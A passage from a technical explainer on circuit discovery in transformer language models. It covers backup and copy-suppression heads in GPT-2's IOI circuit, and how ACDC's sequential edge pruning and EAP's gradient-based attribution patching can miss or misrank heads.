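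The shift can also make the damage worse. If B held evidence for the wrong answer, with a value of −1, disabling the first head would lower the output from 0 to −0.91, compared with −0.49 under fixed weights. Something similar happens in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

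### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking for copies they had missed. They knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to affect the logits directly. They selected eight of these, each with an effect above 2%. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two attended mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to tolerate missing parts because of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

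Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout and saw the logit difference fall 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 logits directly in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the knockout. Their contribution grew as more name movers were missing. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

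The name movers and their backups resemble an OR gate, except that the backups only partly compensate when name movers are knocked out. Knockouts therefore understate the importance of the name movers and can miss the backups.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied such compensation at the level of whole layers and named it after the mythical creature that grows new heads. They illustrate it with an output that depends on a component $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and on a later response $f$:

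$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

Knocking out $x$ by setting it to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in two simple cases. In self-repair, the later response $f$ replaces $x$: $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x = 0$, so $y$ equals $u$ either way. In erasure, $f$ cancels $x$ because $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual heads on ordinary text. They compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If disabling a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They measured self-repair in several model families and found it in many heads in later layers.

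The model's compensation for a knocked-out head was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and the correct token's logit rose. For some heads, such as head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not clearly predict the effect of the knockout. An average knockout score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model compensated on any one prompt.

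### Heads that push against the answer

Part of the compensation in the IOI circuit comes from the negative name movers. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, these heads lowered the logit difference by less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it. McDougall and colleagues later explained this behaviour as copy suppression. A copy-suppression head reads from the residual stream which token the model is about to predict, attends to an earlier occurrence of that token, and lowers the token's logit. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less.

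This is cancellation, which differs from an OR gate but has the same effect on a name mover's score. The table below compares the 70% backup from the earlier example with a suppressor that subtracts 0.7 when the primary head is on. The primary head contributes 1 to the logit difference in both cases.

| Later head | Output: both on, primary only, later head only | Knockout of primary | Knockout of later head |
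|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Suppressor | 0.3, 1, 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

In both rows, the output is 0 when neither head works, the interaction term is −0.7, and the primary has the same knockout score. The rows differ in the effect of disabling the later head. Disabling the backup changes nothing, but disabling the suppressor raises the logit difference by 0.7 and also changes the KL divergence. A method based on knockouts can therefore find the suppressor while underrating the primary. If the suppressor cancelled the primary completely, the primary's knockout score would be 0.

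Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposing influence that is already present in the intact model. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value for a matched statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed. A straight line described the result:

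$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that their contribution rose as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error within 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only after a loss would instead have stayed flat and then risen. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

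These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their outputs relate to truth or falsity. But a head with a negative slope isn't necessarily a suppressor, because the line can stay above zero throughout, as it would for a head that helps a little in the intact model and more once the model is damaged. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured fit that description. A gradual response lowers knockout scores just as a sudden one does, since a knockout compares only two states.

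### Layer normalisation

Before GPT-2 small computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, once the stream's mean has been subtracted. Disabling a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head in the last layer when no other component can respond. If $S$ is the scale before the knockout and $S'$ the scale after it,

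$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. For example, let the correct logit be 10 and the head's direct effect 0.5. If the knockout removes all of that effect and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. A 2% change in scale has made up for more than a third of the loss.

The result resembles a weak OR gate, but there is no backup head, because all other contributions to the stream grow together. Two heads that write in the same direction can also become partial substitutes. Suppose each adds 1 in that direction and the rest of the stream has length 1 at right angles to it. The normalised output in that direction is 0.89 with both heads and 0.71 with one. Removing one head therefore lowers the output by 0.19, while restoring one after both are removed raises it by 0.71. If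 the rest of the stream had length 10, these two changes would be almost equal in size.

The contribution of normalisation varies between experiments. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. Ahmad and colleagues, who reversed a signal instead of deleting a head, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Normalisation alone cannot account for the backups in the IOI circuit, because they still showed about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues kept the scale fixed.

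### How much of the loss each mechanism restores

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the compensation on IOI prompts into separate parts. They set the outputs of heads that retrieve the correct name to zero. If $D$ is the direct contribution these heads lose, the actual fall in the logit difference is

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they disabled the ten strongest such heads. The model made up for 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components. The remainder, about 0.14, came from normalisation.

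They also disabled heads in six Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, and chose the heads so that the lost contribution was similar. They then prevented selected backup heads from responding, and finally the copy-suppression heads as well. The table gives the results in logits. A negative loss means the model did better than before.

| Model size (parameters) | Contribution lost | Actual loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressors frozen |
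|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, a researcher who looked only at the actual loss would conclude that the disabled heads did nothing useful. Most of the protection at 410M and 1B came from the suppressors, which lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, compared with 0.2 at 12B. The 410M model therefore had more suppression to release.

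The larger models restored less, but they still had backups. At 12B, freezing the selected backups increased the loss by 0.30, even though the direct contributions of all the remaining heads, apart from the suppressors, had risen by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that opposing changes may partly cancel in that total. Covering 90% of the positive response took only one head at 1B but 34 at 12B. If that pattern holds elsewhere, backups in large models may be harder to find one at a time because each contributes only a small part of the response. The evidence so far comes from a single task built from fixed sentence templates.

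### Many small contributions

Heads can have small individual effects and a large joint effect without depending on one another. If twenty heads each add 0.1 to the logit difference, each head's knockout and restoration scores are 0.1, but disabling all twenty lowers the logit difference by 2. A search that ignores effects below 0.2 would drop the entire group. Because the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, the heads form a large ADDER gate and do not interact.

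Contributions can be close to additive even where softmax lies between them and the output. Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads transmit two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. They replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered sentences, which let them change each signal separately. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference by between 4.4 and 4.9, whether the identity signal was correct, random or reversed. The formula

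$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{id}}$$

reproduced their results with an average error of 7% of the model's normal logit difference. Each $s$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and a random identity signal counts as 0. The two signals therefore behave almost like an ADDER gate.

A head can score low because it is irrelevant, because another head can replace it, or because it is one small part of a large sum, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment by Michel and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model with 144 heads, in which disabling most heads individually made little difference. Any of the three explanations could apply to those heads. A lower threshold and more prompts would help to recover the parts of a sum, but not a perfect backup.

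## How ACDC removes edges one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole model and uses the knockout test to try removing each edge once. Any edge it removes stays removed while it tests the rest. A head that looks unimportant in the intact model can therefore become important later in the search, after ACDC has removed the head that could replace it.

### The algorithm

Conmy and colleagues start from a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. Let $G$ be the full graph and $H$ the graph that remains at a given point in the search. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

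1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save all activations. Set $H$ equal to $G$.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input. For each component $v$, go through the edges $w \to v$ that enter it.
3. Run the clean prompts with corrupted values on the edge $w \to v$ and on every edge already removed. Call this trial graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Remove $w \to v$ permanently if
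$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$
Otherwise, put it back.

Here $D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H)$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and $H$, averaged over the prompts. The search ends when ACDC has tested every edge once.

Step 4 compares the trial graph with the current graph, so the result for one edge can depend on which edges ACDC has already removed. ACDC therefore doesn't assume that edges have independent effects, but it does assume that one pass of single removals is enough. It never tests removing two edges together or reconsiders an edge it has removed.

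The backward direction helps with heads that work in sequence. When ACDC tests the edge from $w$ to $v$, it has not yet tested any edge that leads into $w$, so $w$ still produces its clean output. For example, ACDC tests an induction head's outgoing edges while the previous-token heads that feed it are still intact.

A head drops out of the circuit once ACDC has removed all of its outgoing edges. Its incoming edges can then no longer affect the output, so ACDC removes them too. Earlier heads that affected the output only through this head then drop out as well. ACDC can also remove a head whose total effect is well above the threshold, if that effect is split among several edges whose individual effects are below it.

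### Gates and the order of tests

The table below uses the gates from the earlier examples to show what ACDC can find in one pass. ACDC tests the edges from heads A, B and C to a shared receiver. If removing an edge loses the behaviour, the metric worsens by more than the threshold. Otherwise, the metric doesn't change.

| The behaviour needs | Kept when the order is A, B, C | Kept when the order is C, B, A |
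|---|---|---|
| both A and B (AND) | A, B | A, B |
| A or B (OR) | B | A |
| any two of A, B and C | B, C | A, B |
| A, and either B or C | A, C | A, B |

If two heads feed an AND gate, removing either one destroys the behaviour, so ACDC keeps both. If they feed an OR gate, removing the first head changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. The behaviour then depends on the second head, so ACDC keeps that one. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. ACDC removed the first input it tested and kept the other.

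In the two-of-three case, every head had knockout and restoration scores of zero. ACDC still finds two of the three heads, because after it removes the first, the other two form an AND gate, and removing either one breaks the behaviour. Scoring each head in the intact model would miss all three.

In all four cases, the heads that ACDC keeps are sufficient for the behaviour, and all of them are necessary within the final circuit. This holds for any all-or-nothing behaviour that adding working heads never breaks. If removing a head broke the behaviour when ACDC tested it, removing that head from the smaller final circuit would break the behaviour too. But the search finds only one such set of heads, and which one it finds depends on the order of the tests.

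When one head only partly substitutes for another, the threshold also matters. In the earlier example of the 70% backup, the primary head contributes 1 to performance, and the backup contributes 0.7 if the primary is missing. For simplicity, the threshold here applies to the loss of performance. With a threshold of 0.2, ACDC keeps the primary and removes the backup, whichever it tests first. With a threshold of 0.4, the result depends on the order. If ACDC tests the primary first, the loss is only 0.3, so it removes the primary and then has to keep the backup. If it tests the backup first, it removes the backup and keeps the primary.

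Conmy and colleagues usually run ACDC from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher to lower head numbers. In the IOI circuit, this order is unfavourable to the backup name movers. The three name movers are 10.0, 9.9 and 9.6, and 10.0 comes last in its layer, so ACDC tests the edges from all the backups in layers 10 and 11 to the output before it tests the corresponding edge of any name mover. At that point the name movers are all working, and the backups contribute little. ACDC can keep them only if the threshold is low enough.

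### Ten identical heads

Order can also decide which heads ACDC drops when none of them can replace another. Suppose ten heads each make the same small contribution to the logits, and these contributions simply add up. Removing one head alone gives a KL divergence of 0.001. Because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift, removing $k$ heads gives $0.001\,k^2$. The $k$-th removal therefore increases it by

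$$0.001\,k^2 - 0.001\,(k-1)^2 = 0.001\,(2k-1).$$

With a threshold of 0.01, the search goes as follows:

| Head tested | KL before | KL if removed | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | remove |
| 2nd | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | remove |
| 3rd | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.005 | remove |
| 4th | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.007 | remove |
| 5th | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.009 | remove |
| 6th to 10th, each | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.011 | keep |

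ACDC removes the first five heads it tests and keeps the last five, although all ten are alike. If it tested them in the reverse order, it would keep the five it had removed. A researcher who saw only one of the two resulting circuits might conclude that five heads perform the task and the other five do not.

Testing removals sequentially still helps here. If ACDC compared every removal with the intact model, removing each head would have an effect of 0.001, and ACDC would remove all ten. With sequential tests, lowering the threshold to 0.005 would keep eight heads, and a threshold of 0.001 or less would keep all of them. But a threshold that low would also keep any other edge with an equally small effect.

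The result gets worse if the group has more heads. Suppose that removing the whole group always gives a divergence of 0.1, as it does for the ten heads, but that the group has $n$ equal members. The last removal increases the divergence the most, by $0.1\,(2n-1)/n^2$. For twenty heads this is 0.00975, just below the threshold, so ACDC removes all twenty. The final divergence is ten times the threshold because the threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total.

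Heads with opposing effects can also mask each other's importance. Suppose ACDC has removed five of the ten helpful heads and then tests a head that pushes the logits as far as one helpful head does, but in the opposite direction. Removing this head partly offsets the earlier removals, so the divergence falls from 0.025 to 0.016. ACDC accepts any removal that lowers the divergence, so it removes the head. If ACDC had tested this head first, removing it would have raised the divergence by 0.001, and ACDC would have kept it at any threshold below that.

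### What ACDC recovered and missed

For the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template and corrupted them with three-name prompts. With $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, but the other 17 were missing. The paper describes the nine as sufficient to complete the task and says they include name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads. However, its next appendix section says the same circuit has no previous-token heads. Neither description includes the negative name movers.

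At a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges, a little over 1% of the graph. This larger circuit included previous-token heads and the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. It also included heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues treat these as extraneous, though some may be real contributors that the manual search overlooked.

Whether ACDC finds the negative name movers also depends on the metric. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC to maximise the logit difference, it didn't find these heads at any threshold. Removing a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score, so ACDC accepts the removal. ACDC can find such heads when it uses the KL divergence, but only with a low threshold.

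They also tried keeping the logit difference close to the full model's value. In one run with an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of the remaining graph varied between 1.5 and 5.0. When the difference was above the full model's value, ACDC discarded helpful components that it would have kept if the difference had been below that value. This made the result depend even more on the order of the tests.

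ACDC gave similar results on two other tasks. One was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to end a range of years with a later year. ACDC found 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand, and they covered all five types of component in that circuit. But the manual circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues implemented it, so ACDC can recover every type of component while missing most of the individual connections.

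In the Docstring task, a four-layer attention-only model fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. With $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC found five heads from the manual circuit and head 1.0, which the researchers behind that circuit had added later. It missed head 1.2, which they had described as supporting but not essential. With $\tau$ lowered to 0.005, ACDC found head 1.2, but the circuit grew from 34 edges to 258. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it also found head 1.2, in a circuit of 98 edges.

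These runs also show how small increases in KL divergence add up over many removals. The 34-edge circuit had a KL divergence of 1.2 from the full model, over 12 times the threshold for a single removal. Its average logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. The manual circuit with 37 edges did about as badly, at −1.6. The 258-edge circuit had an average logit difference of 0.58.

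To compare settings without choosing one threshold, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured how well it separated the edges of the manual circuits from all others. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than random selection.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
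|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

ACDC did well on all three tasks when it used the KL divergence and corrupted values, but with a different metric it performed close to chance on IOI and Greater-Than. Conmy and colleagues conclude that the method is not robust. They also warn that the manually found circuits are imperfect standards because they probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

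In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also write that ACDC misses some groups of heads in the manual circuits. They add that other methods struggle to find negative and backup name movers, and that theirs finds them more easily. They were comparing ACDC with their own method, and they scored whole heads, whereas ACDC was designed for edges.

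None of these results shows why ACDC missed a particular head. Conmy and colleagues did not test on real models whether a head that ACDC missed became important when they disabled another one. They consider the OR gate a limitation with "many easy fixes", but say it is less clear which improvements would help most in real language models.

### Changing the order in GPT-2 small

Conmy and colleagues noticed one case in which the order of testing affected their results. In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, ACDC found better circuits for induction when it tested each layer's heads in increasing numerical order. The numbering is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer run in parallel and swapping two of them would not change the model's output.

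In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) systematically tested the effect of order on the IOI task. They ran ACDC on GPT-2 small several times with $\tau = 0.00398$, always searching from later to earlier layers but varying the order of the heads within each layer. They counted the edges that appeared in every circuit and those that appeared in at least one. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which a circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The full model's accuracy is 100%.

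| Replacement values | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 353.4 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zeros | 2,194.7 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

With corrupted values, only about half of an average circuit appeared in every run, and with zeros only about 14% did. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that reordering the heads does not significantly harm circuit quality. The only support for this is the average accuracies, which don't show how much individual runs differed.

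The experiment cannot distinguish the OR gate from the ten identical heads, because both would produce this pattern. In both cases, the testing order determines which of several equivalent heads remain. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the three gates, attribute the variation to OR gates, because ACDC keeps whichever input it tests last. But the circuit varies just as much in the ten-head example, which has no OR gate.

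The counts also refer to edges, so they may overstate how much the selected heads vary, since two circuits can connect the same heads differently. Using another search method, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two IOI circuits that shared 4.1% of their combined edges but 64.2% of their combined components. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for ACDC.

### When a sparse circuit is enough

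Dropping one input of an OR gate is a mistake only if the user wants to find every head that can contribute. Conmy and colleagues instead consider a run successful if the remaining graph is much sparser than the original and still performs the task well. A second input to an OR gate is unnecessary for that goal. Chen and colleagues state in Corollary 2 that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all edges of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one edge of each OR gate.

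A circuit of this kind can be a good starting point for further work. Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The search pointed to an unexpected path through the word "is". They looked at where the heads on that path attended in the unmodified model and ran further patching experiments, and both supported the finding. Missing a second path would not have affected this finding.

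*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that the circuits such methods find are meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is one of many ways the model can perform the task. On this view, ACDC supports the claim that a certain set of heads is enough for the task. It does not support the claim that the other heads play no part, or that disabling the set would stop the behaviour, which is a question of completeness.

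However, Corollary 2 justifies only some omissions. It requires all edges of an ADDER gate, and in the ten-head example ACDC removes half of them. The circuit then lacks half of the group's contribution to the logits, and no remaining head makes up for it. Even a user who wants only a sparse circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour would have reason to lower the threshold.

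## How EAP scores edges with gradients

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests, which can mean more than 30,000 runs on GPT-2 small. EAP replaces these runs with one gradient calculation. A gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly, and EAP uses that rate to predict the effect of a full patch. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) bases the method on attribution patching, an estimate Neel Nanda had proposed earlier.

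### From a patch to a gradient

A patch on the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input to $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$, the difference between the sender's outputs on the corrupted and clean prompts. For a very small change, the metric $M$ changes by that difference times the gradient of $M$ at the receiver's input. EAP applies the same rule to the whole change, however large it is:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{\text{input}(v)} M .$$

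Suppose the sender's output is $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 1)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is $(0.3, 0.5)$. The score is $-2 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.5 = -0.6$, which means the patch is predicted to lower the logit difference by 0.6. In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 768 entries instead of two.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
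2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the outputs again and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric, which gives the gradient at every component's input.
4. Compute the score of every edge, average over many prompt pairs, and keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

One backward pass is enough because a receiver adds up everything it reads. A small change in its input has the same effect whichever sender it comes from, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the score as a product of two parts, one that depends only on the sender and one that depends only on the receiver. This makes scoring very fast. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. Because the edges into a receiver share its gradient, they all score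 zero if that gradient is zero on the clean prompt, however much the senders' outputs change.

The scores of all edges leaving a head add up to the gradient estimate for patching the whole head. If one edge scores 0.5 and another −0.5, the head's total is zero, but EAP still ranks both edges highly because it ignores their signs. Like ACDC, however, EAP may leave out a head whose effect is spread thinly over many edges.

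Because EAP ignores the sign of each score, it can keep heads that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers, which ACDC discarded when Conmy and colleagues used it to maximise the same metric. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, so a head's effects do not cancel if it helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

### Why the KL divergence gives only zeros

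Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for ACDC, but Syed and colleagues point out that EAP cannot use it. EAP computes its gradients at the clean output, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so every edge would get a score of zero.

In the earlier example, two heads each add 0.2 to the logit difference. ACDC can detect the small divergence from disabling one of them if its threshold is low enough, but the gradient at the clean prompt cannot distinguish that head from one that does nothing.

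Syed and colleagues therefore use a task-specific metric, such as the logit difference for IOI, so EAP also has that metric's limits.

### One operating point for every score

EAP computes every gradient on the clean run, with all components working. It does not recompute the gradients as it selects edges, whereas ACDC compares each removal with the graph that remains at that stage. EAP therefore treats heads as independent, and the effect it implies for patching several heads together is the sum of their separate scores.

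A Taylor expansion shows what this sum leaves out. Let $\delta_i$ be the change that a patch makes to the output of head $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient for that output. The matrices $H_{ii}$ and $H_{ij}$ contain the second derivatives. Then

$$\Delta M = \sum_i g_i^\top \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\, \delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j + \dots$$

EAP uses only the first sum. The second sum corrects for curvature in each head's own effect. The third contains the cross terms, which describe how changing one head alters the gradient with respect to another.

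Smooth versions of the gates show how much these terms can matter. Let $x_i$ be 1 when head $i$ has its clean output and 0 when a patch has replaced that output, and allow values in between. To get a smooth formula, multiply each interaction term $m(T)$ by the $x$ values of all heads in $T$ and add up the results. The OR pair has terms 1, 1 and −1, so its formula is

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 - x_2 .$$

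With both heads on, this gradient and the gradient for the second head are both 0, so EAP gives both heads a score of zero. The second derivative for each head alone is also zero, but the cross derivative is −1. Patching both heads changes each $x$ by −1, so the cross term is $(-1)(-1)(-1) = -1$, which is the entire joint effect.

The two-of-three gate has the formula $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$, and its gradient with respect to the first head is $x_2 + x_3 - 2x_2x_3$. This is 0 when all heads are on or all are off. The table gives each head's gradient in both states and its average as all heads move together from off to on.

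| The behaviour needs | All heads on | All heads off | Average along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| both heads (AND) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| either head (OR) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| equal contributions from two heads (ADDER) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| any two of three | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| A, and either B or C | A: 1; B and C: 0 | 0 | A: ⅔; B and C: ⅙ |

Each formula is linear in any one head when the others stay fixed, so the gradient with all heads on equals that head's exact knockout score. EAP still gives zero to both heads of the OR pair, to all three heads of the two-of-three gate, and to B and C in the last row. It ranks both heads of the AND pair highly, but their scores add up to a loss of 2, while the actual loss from knocking out both is 1.

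The averages in the last column are the Shapley values from the earlier examples. For the two-of-three gate, the gradient with every head at level $t$ is $2t - 2t^2$, the same curve as $g(t)$, which averages ⅓ between 0 and 1. Averaging along this path can therefore identify heads whose gradients are zero at both ends.

Real networks need not follow these formulas. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1(1 - x_1)$ to the OR formula changes nothing when each head is fully on or off, so the pair is still an exact OR gate. But with both heads on, the gradient for the first head becomes −½. EAP would predict that patching this head raises performance by ½, although the patch has no effect. Gradients depend on how the model behaves between on and off, which the gates do not define. Gradients averaged along the path still add up to the total change, but formulas that match at on and off can divide that total differently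 among the heads.

### Small gradients and small effects

EAP can miss a head because the gradient underestimates its knockout effect, or because that effect is small. The earlier softmax example shows both problems. If each of the two heads adds 4 to the attention score of "went", the attention weight $w$ is 0.997 with both heads on, 0.845 with one and 0.091 with neither.

The slope of the weight is $w(1-w)$, which is 0.0033 when both heads are on. EAP multiplies this by 4 and predicts that disabling one head lowers the weight by 0.013. The actual drop is 0.15, more than eleven times as large. A better gradient method can correct this estimate, but even 0.15 understates the pair's importance, because disabling both heads lowers the weight by 0.91. The rest of that joint effect appears only when the other head's state changes too.

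### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found underestimates of this kind in real models. They studied attribution patching on individual nodes, treating each head's query, key, value and output at each position as separate nodes. In one test, they gave Pythia-12B a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in and a matching prompt about Beijing. They ranked the nodes by measured patching effect, then again by the gradient estimate.

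The gradient estimate gave low ranks to many nodes with large effects, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, the patch changed the attention weights considerably. This suggests that attention was saturated, with weights so close to 0 or 1 that their slope was almost zero, as in the softmax example.

For queries and keys, the improved method, AtP*, puts the corrupted query or key into the head and recomputes the attention weights exactly. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights, so the linear approximation applies only after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. This correction accounted for most of the improvement in the Barcelona test.

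For the softmax pair, this correction gives exactly 0.15 for each head, because it recomputes the attention with the other head still on. It therefore fixes the gradient error, but a head whose knockout effect is small still gets a small score. Kramár and colleagues also outline a version for edges and a similar correction for MLPs, whose neurons can saturate too.

### Effects that cancel

A gradient can also misestimate a component's effect when the component affects the output in two opposite ways. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the effect through the later layer by 20%, the estimated total becomes $1.0 - 0.96 = 0.04$, one fifth of the true value.

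AtP* handles this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example raises the estimate to 1.0. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other ten layers gives 0.04. GradDrop divides the total by 11 and gets 0.13, about three times the original estimate.

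Kramár and colleagues looked for this cancellation in the three most underestimated neurons that GradDrop corrected. The ratio of direct to total effect was 5.35 for one and 12.2 for another, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain its underestimate.

GradDrop may also help detect some heads whose knockout effect really is small. In the example above, the later layer could be compensating for the head, as the backup name movers do for the name movers. Blocking the gradient through that layer then reveals part of the head's direct effect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that patching itself underrates components when later layers compensate for their loss, and suggest that GradDrop may partly offset this.

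The backup head that makes the repair is harder to find. In Gong and colleagues' example, its derivative is zero because the primary head is on. GradDrop doesn't change that, because it leaves all activations at their clean values. It could find such a backup only if the zero derivative came from paths in separate layers cancelling out.

GradDrop also takes a lot of compute, because it adds about one backward pass per layer. It helps less over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the query and key correction for attention nodes on a set of prompts. They also found that AtP* matched patching notably less well on IOI when they measured restoration instead of knockout, and they could not explain why.

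### Head 4.11

Attribution patching can underestimate a known IOI head's effect enough to leave the head out of the circuit. Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their patching effects over 50 IOI prompts, using the log-probability of the correct name as the metric. Head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at only 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a search for a 26-head circuit would have excluded it.

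The paper calls 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous-token head. This difference does not affect the scores. Head 2.2 has a similar function and might have been expected to compensate for 4.11. Head 4.11 may still have had a large effect of its own in this test because patching in a corrupted value can add false information, whereas setting the output to zero would add none.

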